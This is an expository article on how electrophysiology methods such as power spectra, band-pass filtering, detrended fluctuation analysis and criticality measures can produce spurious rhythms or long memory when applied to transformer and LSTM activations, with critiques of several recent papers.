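# Spurious findings when neuroscience signal analysis is applied to neural network activations

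## What does it mean to treat a network's activations as a recording?

Electrophysiologists study the electrical activity of the nervous system. Over roughly a century, they have developed mathematical tools for finding rhythms, synchrony and coupling in the voltages that electrodes record from a brain. Artificial neural networks, the systems behind today's language models, also produce long streams of numbers as they run. These numbers, called activations, are the intermediate values a network computes between its input and output. Some researchers now analyze them with the same tools.

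*Analytical methods and experimental approaches for electrophysiological studies of brain oscillations* (Gross, 2014) points to many studies that link particular cognitive processes to brain oscillations with a specific timing, location and frequency. A similar catalogue for language models would help researchers work out how they compute. But many of the same measures also give positive results on random noise, on untrained networks, and on patterns that were already in the input text. A positive result therefore needs a good deal of interpretation before it counts as a discovery about the network.

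### The numbers inside a language model

Most language models are transformers, which split their input text into tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks). Each token gets a vector (a list of numbers) that passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the vector of the current one. A small feed-forward network (MLP, for multilayer perceptron) then processes each token's vector separately, and the numbers in its hidden layer are the model's units, or neurons. GPT-2-medium, a small open model, has 24 layers with 16 heads each and gives every token a vector of 1,024 numbers.

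The heads and the MLP add their outputs to the token's vector and overwrite nothing. This running total is the residual stream. Chakrabarti, Johnson-Leung and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Hoc Understanding of Metaphor Processing in Decoder-Only Language Models*, write one layer's step in essentially this form, where ℓ counts layers:

x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

Each layer starts from the sum of everything before it, so neighbouring layers tend to hold similar vectors even before training. The model turns the last layer's vector into a score for every possible next token, and a sampling rule picks one.

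A researcher makes an activation series by listing the values of one of these quantities (a single unit, the output of a head, an average over many units) in order along some axis, and the choice of axis matters a great deal.

### The numbers in a brain recording

In electroencephalography (EEG), electrodes on the scalp measure voltages hundreds of times a second, and the samples form a trace. Donoghue, Schaworonkow and Voytek explain in *Methodological considerations for studying neural oscillations* that such signals largely reflect the summed currents of thousands to millions of neurons.

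Eight samples are enough to show the main operations:

3, −1, −1, −1, 3, −1, −1, −1

The series (3, −1, −1, −1, 3, −1, −1, −1) has a mean of zero and a variance of 3. It is the sum of a slower wave (2, 0, −2, 0, 2, 0, −2, 0), which takes four samples per cycle, and a faster one (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1), which takes two. The **power spectrum** gives the share of the variance at each frequency. Two thirds of it is at a quarter of a cycle per sample, and one third is at half a cycle per sample. A unit that jumps on every fourth token and stays at a constant lower value in between would produce the same eight numbers, so two frequencies in the spectrum do not imply that the system contains two processes.

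A **band-pass filter** keeps a chosen range of frequencies. Set around a quarter of a cycle per sample, it returns the slower wave alone. The **instantaneous phase** is the position of that filtered wave within its cycle: 0°, 90°, 180°, 270°, and round again. The usual way to compute it, which *Quantifying cortex-wide traveling brain waves of complex patterns with a graph-based algorithm* spells out for electrodes on the cortex, pairs the filtered series x with its Hilbert transform H[x], a copy that lags by a quarter cycle at every frequency. The two together form a complex number,

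x + iH[x] = A(cos φ + i sin φ),

whose length A is the instantaneous amplitude and whose angle φ is the phase. Two series are in synchrony when the difference between their phases stays roughly constant.

**Cross-frequency coupling** is a statistical dependence between a slow and a fast component of a signal. Suppose a series contains a slow wave with 32 samples per cycle and a fast wave with four. If the fast wave swings by 3 near each peak of the slow wave and by only 1 near each trough, its amplitude depends on the slow wave's phase.

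Real recordings also contain a lot of activity with no rhythm. Donoghue and colleagues describe this aperiodic background as power that falls with frequency f roughly as 1/f^χ, with χ often between 0 (white noise, with equal power at every frequency) and 4. A sustained rhythm appears as a peak on top of that slope.

### Three candidates for time

A brain recording has one time axis, but a language model has at least three candidates. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, calls them clocks and writes each as an iterated map. On any of them, N evenly spaced samples can separate two frequencies only if they differ by at least about 1/N of a cycle per sample, and cannot show frequencies above half a cycle per sample.

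The first clock counts layers. For a fixed text and fixed weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets), the map is the residual step

x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + f_ℓ(x(ℓ)),

where f_ℓ stands for the heads and the MLP of layer ℓ. Frequency here means cycles per layer. Farid puts the length of this clock at between 6 and about 100 steps. A 12-layer model gives 13 samples including the starting vector, hence six distinct non-zero frequencies; one minute of EEG at 250 samples a second gives 15,000 samples. Each layer also has its own weights, so the rule that would have to carry a wave forward changes at every step.

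Chakrabarti and colleagues analyze how activations change across layers when the same word appears in literal and metaphorical sentences, such as a weight that crushed a box and news that crushed someone's hopes. They project the residual stream onto one direction, connect the values at successive layers with straight lines, and measure the frequency content near each layer with wavelets, which are short wave packets of adjustable width. In every model they tested, the energy was spread over more scales for metaphorical words, and the difference remained significant in a permutation test. At the smallest scale, their wavelet completes about 0.8 of a cycle per layer, above the limit of one half, so the energy there depends on the method of interpolating between layers. The contrast could still be real because both kinds of sentence go through the same procedure, but it is safer to read it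 as a difference in how updates are distributed across layers than as a difference in rhythm.

Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025), in *In Machina N400*, go further and treat the 32 layers of the model Phi-2 as stages of cortical processing over time. They fed it sentences with sensible or absurd endings, and a simple classifier separated the two kinds best at layer 22. They compare this late peak with the N400, a voltage dip about 400 milliseconds after a person encounters an anomalous word. A layer has no set duration in milliseconds, and they concede that any translation of depth into real time is indirect.

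The second clock counts training steps. The state is now the full set of weights θ, and the map is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η P ∇L(θ(t)),

where L is the loss (the error that training reduces), ∇L its gradient, η the step size and P a rescaling that some optimisers apply. On this axis a frequency can have a precise cause. Near a minimum with curvature λ, plain gradient descent multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ at each step. Once ηλ exceeds 1 the multiplier is negative and the weights hop from side to side, and once it exceeds 2 the hops start to grow. Farid trained a one-block transformer in this regime and found the predicted peak in the spectrum of its loss, at half a cycle per step.

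Training can run for hundreds of thousands of steps, but a series of activations across those steps needs a saved copy of the weights for each sample, and developers save few copies. Sparse saving can also hide a rhythm completely. If an activation alternated between two values from one step to the next, copies saved every thousand steps would always give the same value.

The third clock counts generated tokens. With the weights fixed, the model samples a token y from its scores z at temperature T, a setting that controls how random the choice is, and appends it to the context s:

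y(n+1) ~ softmax(z(s(n))/T), s(n+1) = (s(n), y(n+1))

When a network's activations are treated as a recording, each token is a time step, so frequency is measured in cycles per token. When Farid ran GPT-2 for 576 tokens at a low temperature, the text fell into a loop that repeated every 19 tokens, a frequency of 1/19, or about 0.05, cycles per token. At higher temperatures, coherent and incoherent text both gave nearly flat spectra.

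Series on the token axis are longer than those on the layer axis but still short by laboratory standards. *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* (Ugail and Howard, 2026) studies phase synchrony in GPT-2-medium using 256 samples per channel, and contrasts one sample per token with the 250 to 1,000 samples per second of EEG. GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens. Newer models accept far more, so researchers can record longer token series if their choice of model and budget allow it, but a model's architecture fixes its number of layers.

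Either layers or tokens can serve as the time axis of the recording, and generating each token involves a full pass through the layers. A statement such as "the activity slows down over time" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the axis.

### Why the neuron index is not a fourth

A layer's units are numbered too, so software can compute a spectrum along them, but the result means nothing because the order is arbitrary. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) review the reason in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. Swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the function the network computes. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) writes the layer's output as a sum over its units, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

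Suppose the eight numbers above were the activations of eight units at one moment. Reordering the units as 3, 3, −1, −1, −1, −1, −1, −1 would not change the network's behaviour, but the share of variance at an eighth of a cycle per unit would rise from zero to 57%. Attention heads allow more than reordering. Zhao and colleagues note that, in the standard attention formula, one can mix the coordinates of a head's queries by any invertible matrix and undo the mixing in its keys. A series from a single query coordinate therefore depends on which of these equivalent versions training happened to produce.

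### What the borrowed tools leave behind, and what they gain

Several features of a laboratory recording have no counterpart in a network, including a physical sampling rate. Donoghue and colleagues list the usual brain bands: delta (1–4 Hz), theta (4–8 Hz), alpha (8–12 Hz) and beta (13–30 Hz). A fluctuation of 0.2 cycles per token would be a 10 Hz "alpha" rhythm on a computer that produces 50 tokens a second and a 20 Hz "beta" rhythm on one twice as fast, even though every activation is the same. Ugail and Howard state that their band of 0.05 to 0.15 cycles per token is not analogous to an EEG band.

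Network activations also have no sensor noise or volume conduction (the spread of current through tissue), because researchers read each unit's value directly from memory. *Neural synchrony within the motor system* explains that volume conduction in EEG carries one source to several electrodes at once, so neighbouring traces look synchronised with no delay between them, and true zero-delay synchrony becomes very hard to distinguish from this effect. *A Tutorial Review of Functional Connectivity Analysis Methods and Their Interpretational Pitfalls* lists other causes of spurious connections, including common input, which remains a problem in neural networks. In a transformer, for example, all the attention heads in a layer read from the same residual stream.

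In exchange the researcher gets access that no physiologist has. The essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists the advantages: the responses of all neurons to as many inputs as one likes, the exact weights of every connection, the freedom to silence or edit any part, and the chance to go back and record again from the same neurons, which have not changed. Different laboratories can even study the same individual neuron. Unit 4c:447 of the image network InceptionV1 detects cars, and it does so in everyone's copy. (The number serves as an address, which is all a neuron index is good for.)

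Access to every activation means more signals to test, and so more false positives. GPT-2-medium's 24 layers have 24,576 residual-stream coordinates for every text. If none were rhythmic, a perfectly calibrated test at the 5% level would still flag about 1,200 of them. A search for synchrony between coordinates would test about 300 million pairs, each of which could produce a false positive.

### Two meanings of "spectral"

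Papers on language models use "spectral" for both frequency spectra, which describe variation along an ordered axis, and eigenvalue spectra, which describe matrices. For example, the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of a set of activations are the variances along the activations' principal directions. Shuffling the order of the tokens in a recording distinguishes the two kinds of spectrum, because it destroys any rhythm over tokens but leaves the covariance eigenvalues unchanged.

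*The Spectral Geometry of Thought* (Liu, 2026) finds that in 9 of 11 models an exponent α, which describes the space of hidden activations, is lower during reasoning than during factual recall. This result concerns geometry and does not imply oscillation. *A Graph Signal Processing Framework for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Noël, 2025) is easier to misread because it reports "high-frequency energy". Noël treats tokens as points in a network, with links weighted by how strongly the tokens attend to one another, and takes the eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian, a matrix built from those links. The term "frequency" is used because these eigenvectors would be ordinary sine waves if the links formed a simple ring. On a real attention pattern, high frequency means that strongly linked tokens have different activations, regardless of their positions in the text. Noël's figure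 of 0.14 for GPT-2's last layer on factual statements therefore does not mean that 14% of the variance is in fast fluctuations from token to token.

### Three ways a finding can mislead

Even when a frequency is reported on a sensible axis, the analysis itself may have produced it, which would make it an **artefact**. Donoghue and colleagues filtered simulated noise that had no rhythm into the standard brain frequency bands, and every filtered trace looked like an oscillation. To check for this, researchers can run the same procedure on surrogate data, which are artificial series that keep chosen properties of the original but lack the one being tested.

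A pattern can also be truly present in the activations without having been learned. Such an **inherited pattern** comes from the input or the architecture. Farid measured how closely the vectors of different tokens align in GPT-2, on a scale where 1 means they all point the same way. With random weights and no training, alignment rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over the twelve layers, which looks like units synchronizing. In the trained model, alignment started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87.

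Finally, the network may have learned the pattern but not use it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information that an observer can decode from information that later stages of the system use. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. Language models likewise encode grammatical properties that their training task never required.

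The natural test is to remove the pattern and see whether the output changes, but both small and large effects can be hard to interpret. Hu and colleagues note that when a researcher disables an attention head, later components can partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input, so a small effect does not prove that the head does nothing. A large effect shows that the head matters but not what it does. They recommend first stating the proposed operation, then using it to predict which downstream quantities should change, how they should change, and which should stay the same.

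## When does a frequency spectrum show a rhythm or long memory that is not there?

Every spectrum has a highest point, even that of random noise, so a highest point alone is not evidence of a rhythm. Many quantities also fall close to a straight line on logarithmic axes if the range is short enough, and researchers often take such a line as a sign of long memory or criticality. Both mistakes are easy to make with series as short as those from language models.

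### From samples to frequencies

To estimate a spectrum, software subtracts the mean of the series and usually multiplies the series by a taper, a curve that falls to zero at both ends. It then measures how well the result matches waves that complete 1, 2, 3 or more whole cycles over the recording. For N samples x(0) to x(N−1), the power at k cycles per recording is

P(k) = |Σ x(n) e^(−2πikn/N)|² / N

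A spectrum computed from N samples has frequencies of k/N cycles per sample, where k is a whole number no larger than N/2. A 32-layer model gives one value per layer, so the spectrum across layers has only 16 non-zero frequencies, however long the text is. The four slowest have periods of 32, 16, 10.7 and 8 layers, with nothing in between. Adding the starting vector makes 33 samples but still gives 16 non-zero frequencies.

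Even for white noise, the estimate at each frequency varies around the true level with a standard deviation as large as its mean. The tallest peak is on average about 5.4 times the true level for 256 tokens of noise, and about 3.3 times for 32 layers. A longer recording does not smooth the spectrum, because it adds more frequencies instead of making each estimate more precise.

Welch's method smooths the spectrum by cutting the series into overlapping segments and averaging their spectra. Gerster, Waterstraat and colleagues (2022), in *Separating Neural Oscillations from Aperiodic 1/f Activity*, use half-overlapping segments of one second, and a three-minute recording contains 359 of these. A series of 256 tokens contains only seven half-overlapping segments of 64 tokens, so averaging smooths its spectrum less, and the short segments widen the spacing between frequencies to 1/64 of a cycle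 per token.

### Leakage, drifts and jumps

A wave that completes exactly four cycles in 32 samples appears at a single frequency, but one that completes four and a half falls between two. Each of those two frequencies receives about 40% of the wave's power, and the remaining fifth spreads over the others. This spreading is called leakage. The Hann window, a common taper that Gerster and colleagues also use, suppresses leakage into distant frequencies but widens every peak, which is a problem when there are only 16 frequencies.

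Drifts cause more trouble. If an activation rises in a straight line across 32 layers, 61% of its variance appears at one cycle per 32 layers, and the power at higher frequencies falls roughly as 1/f². The residual stream is a running total, so any coordinate whose updates keep the same sign will drift like this. If a series instead jumps once, halfway through, 81% of its variance appears at the lowest frequency. Neither series repeats. Subtracting a fitted line removes the drift but not the jump, so plotting the series helps before interpreting a slow peak.

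### Cycles from random numbers

A moving average can generate an irregular oscillation even when the original data had none (Weisstein, *Slutzky-Yule Effect*). In 1927 the Moscow statistician Eugen Slutsky took random numbers from a public lottery and replaced each with an average over its neighbours. The Minneapolis Fed's *The Meaning of Slutsky* describes the resulting waves as indistinguishable from business cycles. The English version of his work, *The Summation of Random Causes as the Source of Cyclic Processes* (Slutzky, 1937), compares economic cycles to waves on the sea, which follow one another without ever repeating exactly. Also in 1927, the statistician Udny Yule obtained similar cycles by feeding random shocks into an equation in which each value depends on the previous two.

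The effect occurs because neighbouring values of a ten-token moving average share nine of their ten inputs, which gives them a correlation of 0.9 when the input is white noise. White noise crosses its mean every two tokens on average, but the smoothed series crosses only about every seven, so one full swing up and down takes about 14 tokens.

A band-pass filter produces more convincing waves. Suppose a filter is applied to white noise over 256 tokens and keeps only 0.05 to 0.15 cycles per token, the band that Ugail and Howard used for GPT-2-medium. The output has a fifth of the original variance and looks like a wave that swells and fades, with about 26 cycles and an average period of 9.7 tokens. That period comes from the filter's settings, so any noise with a flat spectrum would give the same one.

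The autocorrelation, which is the correlation of a series with a delayed copy of itself, distinguishes the filtered noise from a steady rhythm. At a delay of ten tokens, the autocorrelation is close to one for a rhythm with a ten-token period, but zero for the filtered noise.

Pollock, in *Spurious Cycles in Macroeconomic Data*, objects that the filters economists now commonly use cannot induce spurious fluctuations. This is partly right, because a linear filter only rescales the components already in a series, and white noise contains every frequency, including 0.1 cycles per token. The error is to treat a wave that is visible after filtering as evidence that its frequency stood out in the original series.

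### Band power without a rhythm

Power in a frequency band is hard to interpret because brain spectra are not flat. Donoghue, Haller and colleagues, in *Parameterizing neural power spectra into periodic and aperiodic components* (2020), point out that even a single spike has power at every frequency. They list four changes that can lower the power in a band. A rhythm can weaken or move to another frequency, or, even with no rhythm present, power can drop at all frequencies or the slope of the aperiodic background can change.

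Suppose the background power in a model's activations falls as 1/f for one text and as 1/f^1.5 for another, and the two curves meet at 0.2 cycles per token. At 0.1 cycles per token, the activations for the second text have 41% more power, although neither set contains a rhythm.

Donoghue and colleagues found a real example in resting EEG from 16 younger and 14 older adults. Total alpha-band power differed by 0.45 units between the groups, but subtracting the background reduced the difference to 0.33, so about a quarter of the older group's apparent loss of alpha rhythm came from the background. The older group's alpha was also slower (9.6 Hz versus 10.7 Hz), which moved part of it out of the standard band. The background alone differed significantly between the groups from 1 to 10.5 Hz, which covers several bands that researchers usually describe as rhythms.

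Their remedy is to fit the peaks and the background together, on a logarithmic scale:

log P(f) = b − χ log f + Σ a exp(−(f − c)² / 2w²)

The background has height b and slope χ, and each peak has height a, centre c and width w. *Electrophysiological Frequency Band Ratio Measures Conflate Periodic and Aperiodic Neural Activity* simulates spectra from the same formula and extends the warning to ratios between bands.

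The algorithm, known as FOOOF, first fits a straight line to the spectrum and subtracts it. It then fits a bell curve to the largest remaining peak, removes that peak, and repeats until nothing exceeds two standard deviations. Finally, it subtracts all the peaks from the original spectrum and fits the line again. On simulated spectra with slopes between 0.5 and 2, the median error in the slope was below 0.1. On 64 EEG spectra, the algorithm found an average of 1.71 peaks, while nine human experts found 1.81. Donoghue and colleagues warn against judging a fit by its overall error, because a model with enough peaks will fit any spectrum well.

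Gerster and colleagues found conditions in which the method fails. They simulated a background with a slope of 2 and added white noise, which flattened the spectrum from about 100 Hz upward. The estimated slope was 1.97 when they fitted up to 10 Hz, 1.64 up to 50 Hz and 0.70 up to 200 Hz. In a harsher test, they added rhythms to three spectra with true slopes of 1, 1.5 and 2, hiding where the flattening began. The algorithm returned about 0.77 for all three. A peak that straddles the edge of the fitted range or a wave that is not a smooth sine also distorts the estimate. When they added a 3 Hz sawtooth to noise with a constant slope of 1.8, the estimate rose sharply. The sawtooth's harmonics (components at whole multiples of its frequency) overlapped, so the algorithm could not locate the background beneath them.

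An alternative method, IRASA, stretches and compresses the series in time by many different factors. This moves a rhythm's peak to other frequencies but preserves the shape of a pure power law, so taking the median spectrum across the versions removes the peaks. IRASA works better when peaks lie at the edge of the chosen frequency range, but it also uses data from outside that range. With a maximum factor of 3, a fit from 10 to 100 Hz uses data from 3.3 to 300 Hz.

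Even a well-measured spectral background can come from a source other than the one being studied. *Age-related changes in ‘cortical’ 1/f dynamics are linked to cardiac activity* links some of the change in the background's slope with age to the heart. It also repeats the fit over many frequency ranges, a precaution worth copying.

Using FOOOF on network activations requires changing its defaults. The default minimum peak width is 0.5 Hz, but on the token axis the whole spectrum runs from 0 to 0.5 cycles per token, so the narrowest allowed peak is as wide as the entire axis. On the layer axis, fitting a background and even one peak means estimating five parameters from 16 points.

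### Measuring long memory

A series has short memory if its autocorrelation decays exponentially, with a characteristic time after which little correlation remains. With long memory, the autocorrelation decays as a power of the delay, so there is no such time. The Hurst exponent H summarises this difference. The range covered by the running sum of deviations from the mean grows as s^H, where s is the number of samples. Independent values give H = 0.5, as does short memory once s is large enough. Persistent long memory gives a value between 0.5 and 1.

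Detrended fluctuation analysis (DFA) estimates this exponent while removing slow drifts. It computes the running sum of the series, divides it into windows of length s and fits a straight line within each window. F(s) is the typical size of the deviations from these lines. The researcher repeats the calculation for many window lengths and plots log F(s) against log s. The slope α estimates H if the series is stationary, meaning that its statistical properties do not change over time.

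Fitting a straight line in each window removes only straight drifts from the running sum. *Effect of Trends on Detrended Fluctuation Analysis*, by Hu, Ivanov and colleagues, shows that linear, periodic and power-law trends in the data all bend the plot, and that the bends can be mistaken for a change in the underlying correlations. *Fractal and Multifractal Time Series* (2008) recommends repeating the analysis with higher-order curves in each window. If a trend caused the bend, it then moves to longer windows or disappears.

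### How short memory passes for long

Even without any trend, DFA needs long windows. Consider a first-order autoregressive series, in which each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus fresh noise:

x(t) = 0.9 x(t−1) + noise

Its autocorrelation at a delay of τ tokens is 0.9^τ, which has a characteristic time of 9.5 tokens. This is textbook short memory, and the correct Hurst exponent is 0.5. The power at zero frequency is nevertheless (1.9/0.1)² = 361 times the power at the highest frequency, so the spectrum slopes steeply downward and could be mistaken for a power law. The expected slope of the DFA plot depends on the windows:

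| Window lengths (tokens) | Slope α |
|---|---|
| 4 to 8 | 1.43 |
| 8 to 16 | 1.33 |
| 16 to 32 | 1.21 |
| 32 to 64 | 1.03 |
| 64 to 128 | 0.84 |
| 128 to 256 | 0.69 |
| 512 to 1,024 | 0.55 |

A researcher who used windows of 4, 8, 16 and 32 tokens would get α = 1.32, and the straight line would account for 99.9% of the variance in the four points. A good linear fit is therefore not evidence of long memory. White noise gives about 0.57 over the same windows, so values slightly above 0.5 are not evidence of it either. The same caution applies to the Hurst exponents reported for GPT-2.

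Statisticians have long known about this bend. *Detrended Fluctuation Analysis of Autoregressive Processes* (2007) uses it to study short memory. *Theoretical foundation of detrending methods for fluctuation analysis* (2018) concludes that these methods can hardly distinguish short from long memory without a relatively large amount of data. *Detecting Long-range Correlations with Detrended Fluctuation Analysis* tests for such bends by averaging over 100 series of 200,000 points each, far longer than a typical prompt. *Assessment of long-range correlation in animal behaviour time series* (2013) describes four DNA sequences of more than 300,000 bases, which is enough to reject short memory when the departure from the uncorrelated value is as small as 0.032, if the assumed statistical model holds.

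*Fractal and Multifractal Time Series* suggests averaging the data into blocks longer than any plausible short memory, then checking whether several methods still find correlations. With a characteristic time of 9.5 tokens, blocks might need 30 tokens or more, so a 256-token series would supply at most eight. A practical alternative for short series is to fit an autoregressive model, simulate many series of the same length from it, and compare their α values with the observed one. Phase-randomised surrogates can't replace these simulations because they preserve the spectrum, and therefore the correlations being tested.

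### Power laws and criticality

Some researchers infer from power laws that a system is critical, meaning that it sits at a continuous transition between two phases. A magnet, for example, is critical at the temperature where it loses its magnetisation. At such a transition, correlations extend over all distances and many quantities follow power laws. According to the criticality hypothesis, brains operate near such a transition and process information well because of it.

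Much of the evidence comes from neuronal avalanches, which are bursts of activity with silence before and after. The usual model is a branching process, in which each active unit activates m others on average. Activity dies out if m is below 1 and can grow without limit if m is above 1. At m = 1, avalanche sizes follow a power law with exponent −3/2. *Scaling properties of neuronal avalanches are consistent with critical dynamics* (2009) reports several further regularities in cortical tissue, including that avalanches cluster around large ones much like earthquake aftershocks, and concludes that the network is critical.

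Most of the standard signatures of criticality can appear without it. *Can power-law scaling and neuronal avalanches arise from stochastic dynamics?* (2009) cites a study of awake cats in which electrical field potentials had 1/f spectra while the neurons themselves showed no sign of criticality. *Power-law statistics and universal scaling in the absence of criticality* (2015) finds exponents of −3/2 for avalanche size and −2 for duration in networks that are not critical, and avalanches of different durations collapse onto a common shape. A much simpler model, made of weakly correlated units with similar statistics, gives the same exponents and the same collapse. Avalanche size, duration and shape therefore give little support to the criticality hypothesis, although a non-critical account would still have to explain the clustering in time.

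A relation between exponents has served as a stricter test. If avalanche sizes follow a power law with exponent α_s, durations one with exponent α_T, and average size grows with duration as T^γ, then

(α_T − 1) / (α_s − 1) = γ

*A Critical Assessment of the Brain Criticality Hypothesis* (Sipling, Zhang and Di Ventra, 2026) notes that this holds for any scale-invariant system, critical or not. It favours another explanation, in which fast activity depends on resources that recover slowly and so carry a record of the past. If criticality caused the power laws, they should quickly disappear as the system moves away from the critical point, whereas in the slow-resource account they persist over a wide range of recovery times.

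### Two claims about artificial networks

In *Towards Critical Branching Mechanism in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ren and Feng (2026) looked for avalanches in long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read a text one token at a time and carry a hidden state forward. They trained networks with 8 to 128 hidden units to classify film reviews, all cut or padded to 500 tokens. They counted a unit as active when its value deviated from its own average by more than a chosen threshold. In trained networks with eight units, avalanche sizes followed a power law with an exponential cutoff, but the exponent changed substantially with the threshold. In networks with 16 or more units, avalanche sizes did not follow a power law.

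Ren and Feng describe the small networks as near-critical because their branching parameter m came close to 0.9, but that value is not as close to critical as it sounds. A branching process with m = 0.9 and a steady input has the autocorrelation 0.9^τ, the same as the autoregressive series above. One active unit starts an avalanche of ten activations on average, including its own, compared with 100 at m = 0.99.

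The same networks gave DFA slopes of up to about 0.9, corresponding to a spectrum of roughly 1/f^0.8. A single process with m = 0.9 has no long memory, so Ren and Feng propose that each review produces its own value of m. Averaging many exponential decays with different rates can imitate a power law. This explanation is sensible, but it means the average over reviews can show long memory even if no single review has it.

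Training clearly affects the result, because networks with the same architecture and reviews showed fast exponential decay and a bent DFA plot early in training. But padding may also contribute. A 200-token review has 300 padding tokens, and the switch between text and padding could act as a jump whose size depends on what the network has learned. Ren and Feng report no separate analysis of reviews that needed no padding. A few networks did have a simple rhythm, with the hidden state alternating between two points at successive tokens. Ren and Feng excluded these networks, along with some numerical failures, because the branching model does not apply to them.

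*PLDR-LLMs Reason at Self-Organized Criticality* (Gokden, 2026) makes a bolder claim about a modified transformer. The model's attention formula contains an extra matrix G, which it computes from the queries using learned power-law exponents. Gokden trained ten models of about 110 million parameters with different learning-rate schedules. Some wrote grammatical text, and Gokden calls most of these near-critical. The models Gokden calls sub-critical scored worse on benchmarks, and the sample text from one is a string of unrelated words.

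Gokden's main evidence is an "order parameter", which in physics is a quantity that is zero in one phase and non-zero in the other. Gokden defines it as the difference between the internal matrices in two runs of the same model, divided by their average size. For the matrix G, it was at most 0.02 in the five models that Gokden presents as near-critical, and 16 and 47 in the two sub-critical ones. So the five models hold G nearly constant whatever the text. But Gokden does not measure any critical exponent, or the correlation length that the paper describes as diverging. An ordinary transformer is equivalent to a model in which G is always the identity matrix, so its order parameter for G would be exactly zero even before training. The measure also does not track ability reliably. One model whose training became unstable had the largest value, 184, yet averaged 39.2 on six benchmarks, while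 the two sub-critical models each averaged 35.5.

Gokden's formula also allows a more ordinary explanation, which is that G leaks the tokens the model has to predict. The formula computes G from the product QᵀQ, where Q holds the queries. If Q covers the whole training text, G carries information about those tokens. A model that relied on this leak would reach a low training loss but fail when it had to generate text with no later tokens available. Consistent with this, the sub-critical models reached a lower loss than the working ones and then produced gibberish. A model with a constant G would not have this leak. Measuring the loss with G computed only from earlier tokens would test the explanation.

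### A Fourier transform across layers

In *LLM Hallucination Detection*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2025) use a frequency spectrum to predict whether a model's answer to a question is false. They present their detector, HSAD, as a counterpart to human lie detection and describe its input as a temporal signal recorded during generation, but they compute the spectrum across layers at a single token.

HSAD takes four vectors from each layer: the output of attention, the residual stream after adding it, the output of the MLP, and the output of the whole layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so each of its 4,096 coordinates gives a series of 128 values. HSAD computes the spectrum of each series and keeps the strength of the strongest component above zero frequency. A small neural network trained on labelled answers then classifies these 4,096 numbers.

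HSAD predicts false answers well. On four question sets, its AUROC was between 80.7% and 86.7% with Llama and between 82.5% and 94.7% with Qwen-2.5-7B, higher than all ten alternatives. AUROC is the probability that the detector ranks a random false answer above a random correct one, and guessing gives 50%. None of the alternatives was a classifier trained on the raw activations with the same labels, so part of HSAD's advantage may come from the labels.

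The results are weak evidence about rhythms inside the model. The series interleaves four different quantities in a fixed order, so in any network with this architecture, any consistent difference between them creates a pattern that repeats every four samples. Drift across layers adds power at the lowest frequencies. HSAD also keeps only the strength of the strongest component, not its frequency, so its classifier cannot distinguish a slow drift from a fast alternation of equal strength.

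Li and colleagues ran three checks. Using more layers improved performance, and the last token of the answer worked better than five earlier positions. In the most relevant check, they replaced the spectral feature with the maximum of each series, and performance fell. This comparison does not isolate the effect of frequency, because the maximum also depends on the mean of the series, which the spectral feature excludes. The standard deviation of each series would be a fairer replacement, since it does not depend on the mean or use frequencies.

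They did not shuffle the layers or repeat the analysis on an untrained network. An easy shuffle test would be to put the 128 samples in the same random order for every answer and retrain the classifier. This would leave the mean, maximum and standard deviation of each series unchanged. If the detector still worked as well, its success would not depend on the order of the layers, and so would not depend on any rhythm across them.

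## Which rhythms come from the text or the architecture and not from learned computation?

If every sentence in a text is exactly ten tokens long, any unit that responds to full stops will have a steady rhythm of 0.1 cycles per token. The rhythm is real, so comparing it with noise will not rule it out, but it comes from the text. Other rhythms come from the way an architecture encodes position, or from the weights' initial values before training.

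### Rhythms in the text

In a list whose items all take 12 tokens, a unit that responds only to line breaks activates once every 12 tokens. Its spectrum has equally tall peaks at the six multiples of 1/12 of a cycle per token up to 1/2, which look like rhythms with periods of 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and 2 tokens. Prompts that repeat a template, such as a series of worked examples, have the same effect.

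Ordinary prose is less regular. Suppose a series marks each full stop, and sentence lengths vary independently around an average of 20 tokens. With a standard deviation of 2 tokens, the power at one cycle per 20 tokens is about ten times the power at high frequencies. With a standard deviation of 8 tokens, which is closer to ordinary prose, it is only about 9% higher than at high frequencies. Commas and clause boundaries add faster components. The band that Ugail and Howard used for GPT-2-medium covers periods of about 7 to 20 tokens. Clauses and short sentences are commonly that long, so punctuation alone could change the power in the band.

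Tokenisation adds patterns that a reader of the text can't see. If most words in a text take two tokens, a unit that responds to the starts of words will alternate at close to 0.5 cycles per token. Another model might split the same words differently and not show this rhythm.

Rhythms can also come from text the model generated itself. When GPT-2 fell into Farid's 19-token loop, any unit that responded to a particular word in the loop would have had a 19-token period. A unit's spectrum cannot show whether that unit helped cause the loop.

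### How speech drives rhythms in the brain

Neuroscientists have a similar problem with speech. When people listen to someone talking, their auditory cortex shows theta (about 2–8 Hz) and gamma (about 25–150 Hz) activity, and coupling between the two. According to an influential theory, the cortex generates these rhythms itself, using theta to divide speech into syllables and gamma to sample the sounds within them.

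López-Madrona, Giroud and colleagues (2026) applied measures normally used on brain recordings to the sound of speech itself in *Speech is defined by theta-gamma coupled acoustic rhythms*, a reviewed preprint in eLife. They analyzed the envelope (the loudness of the sound over time) of an average of almost six hours of speech in each of 17 languages. The envelope's spectrum had a peak near 5 Hz, roughly the rate of syllables. The phase of its 2–6 Hz component was coupled to its amplitude at 30–50 Hz and 100–150 Hz. Music and environmental sounds did not show this pattern.

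The coupling at 100–150 Hz came from the pitch of the speakers' voices. Even in the sound, the 30–50 Hz "gamma rhythm" consisted of rises in loudness after the start of vowels, each about 25 milliseconds long, rather than a sustained oscillation.

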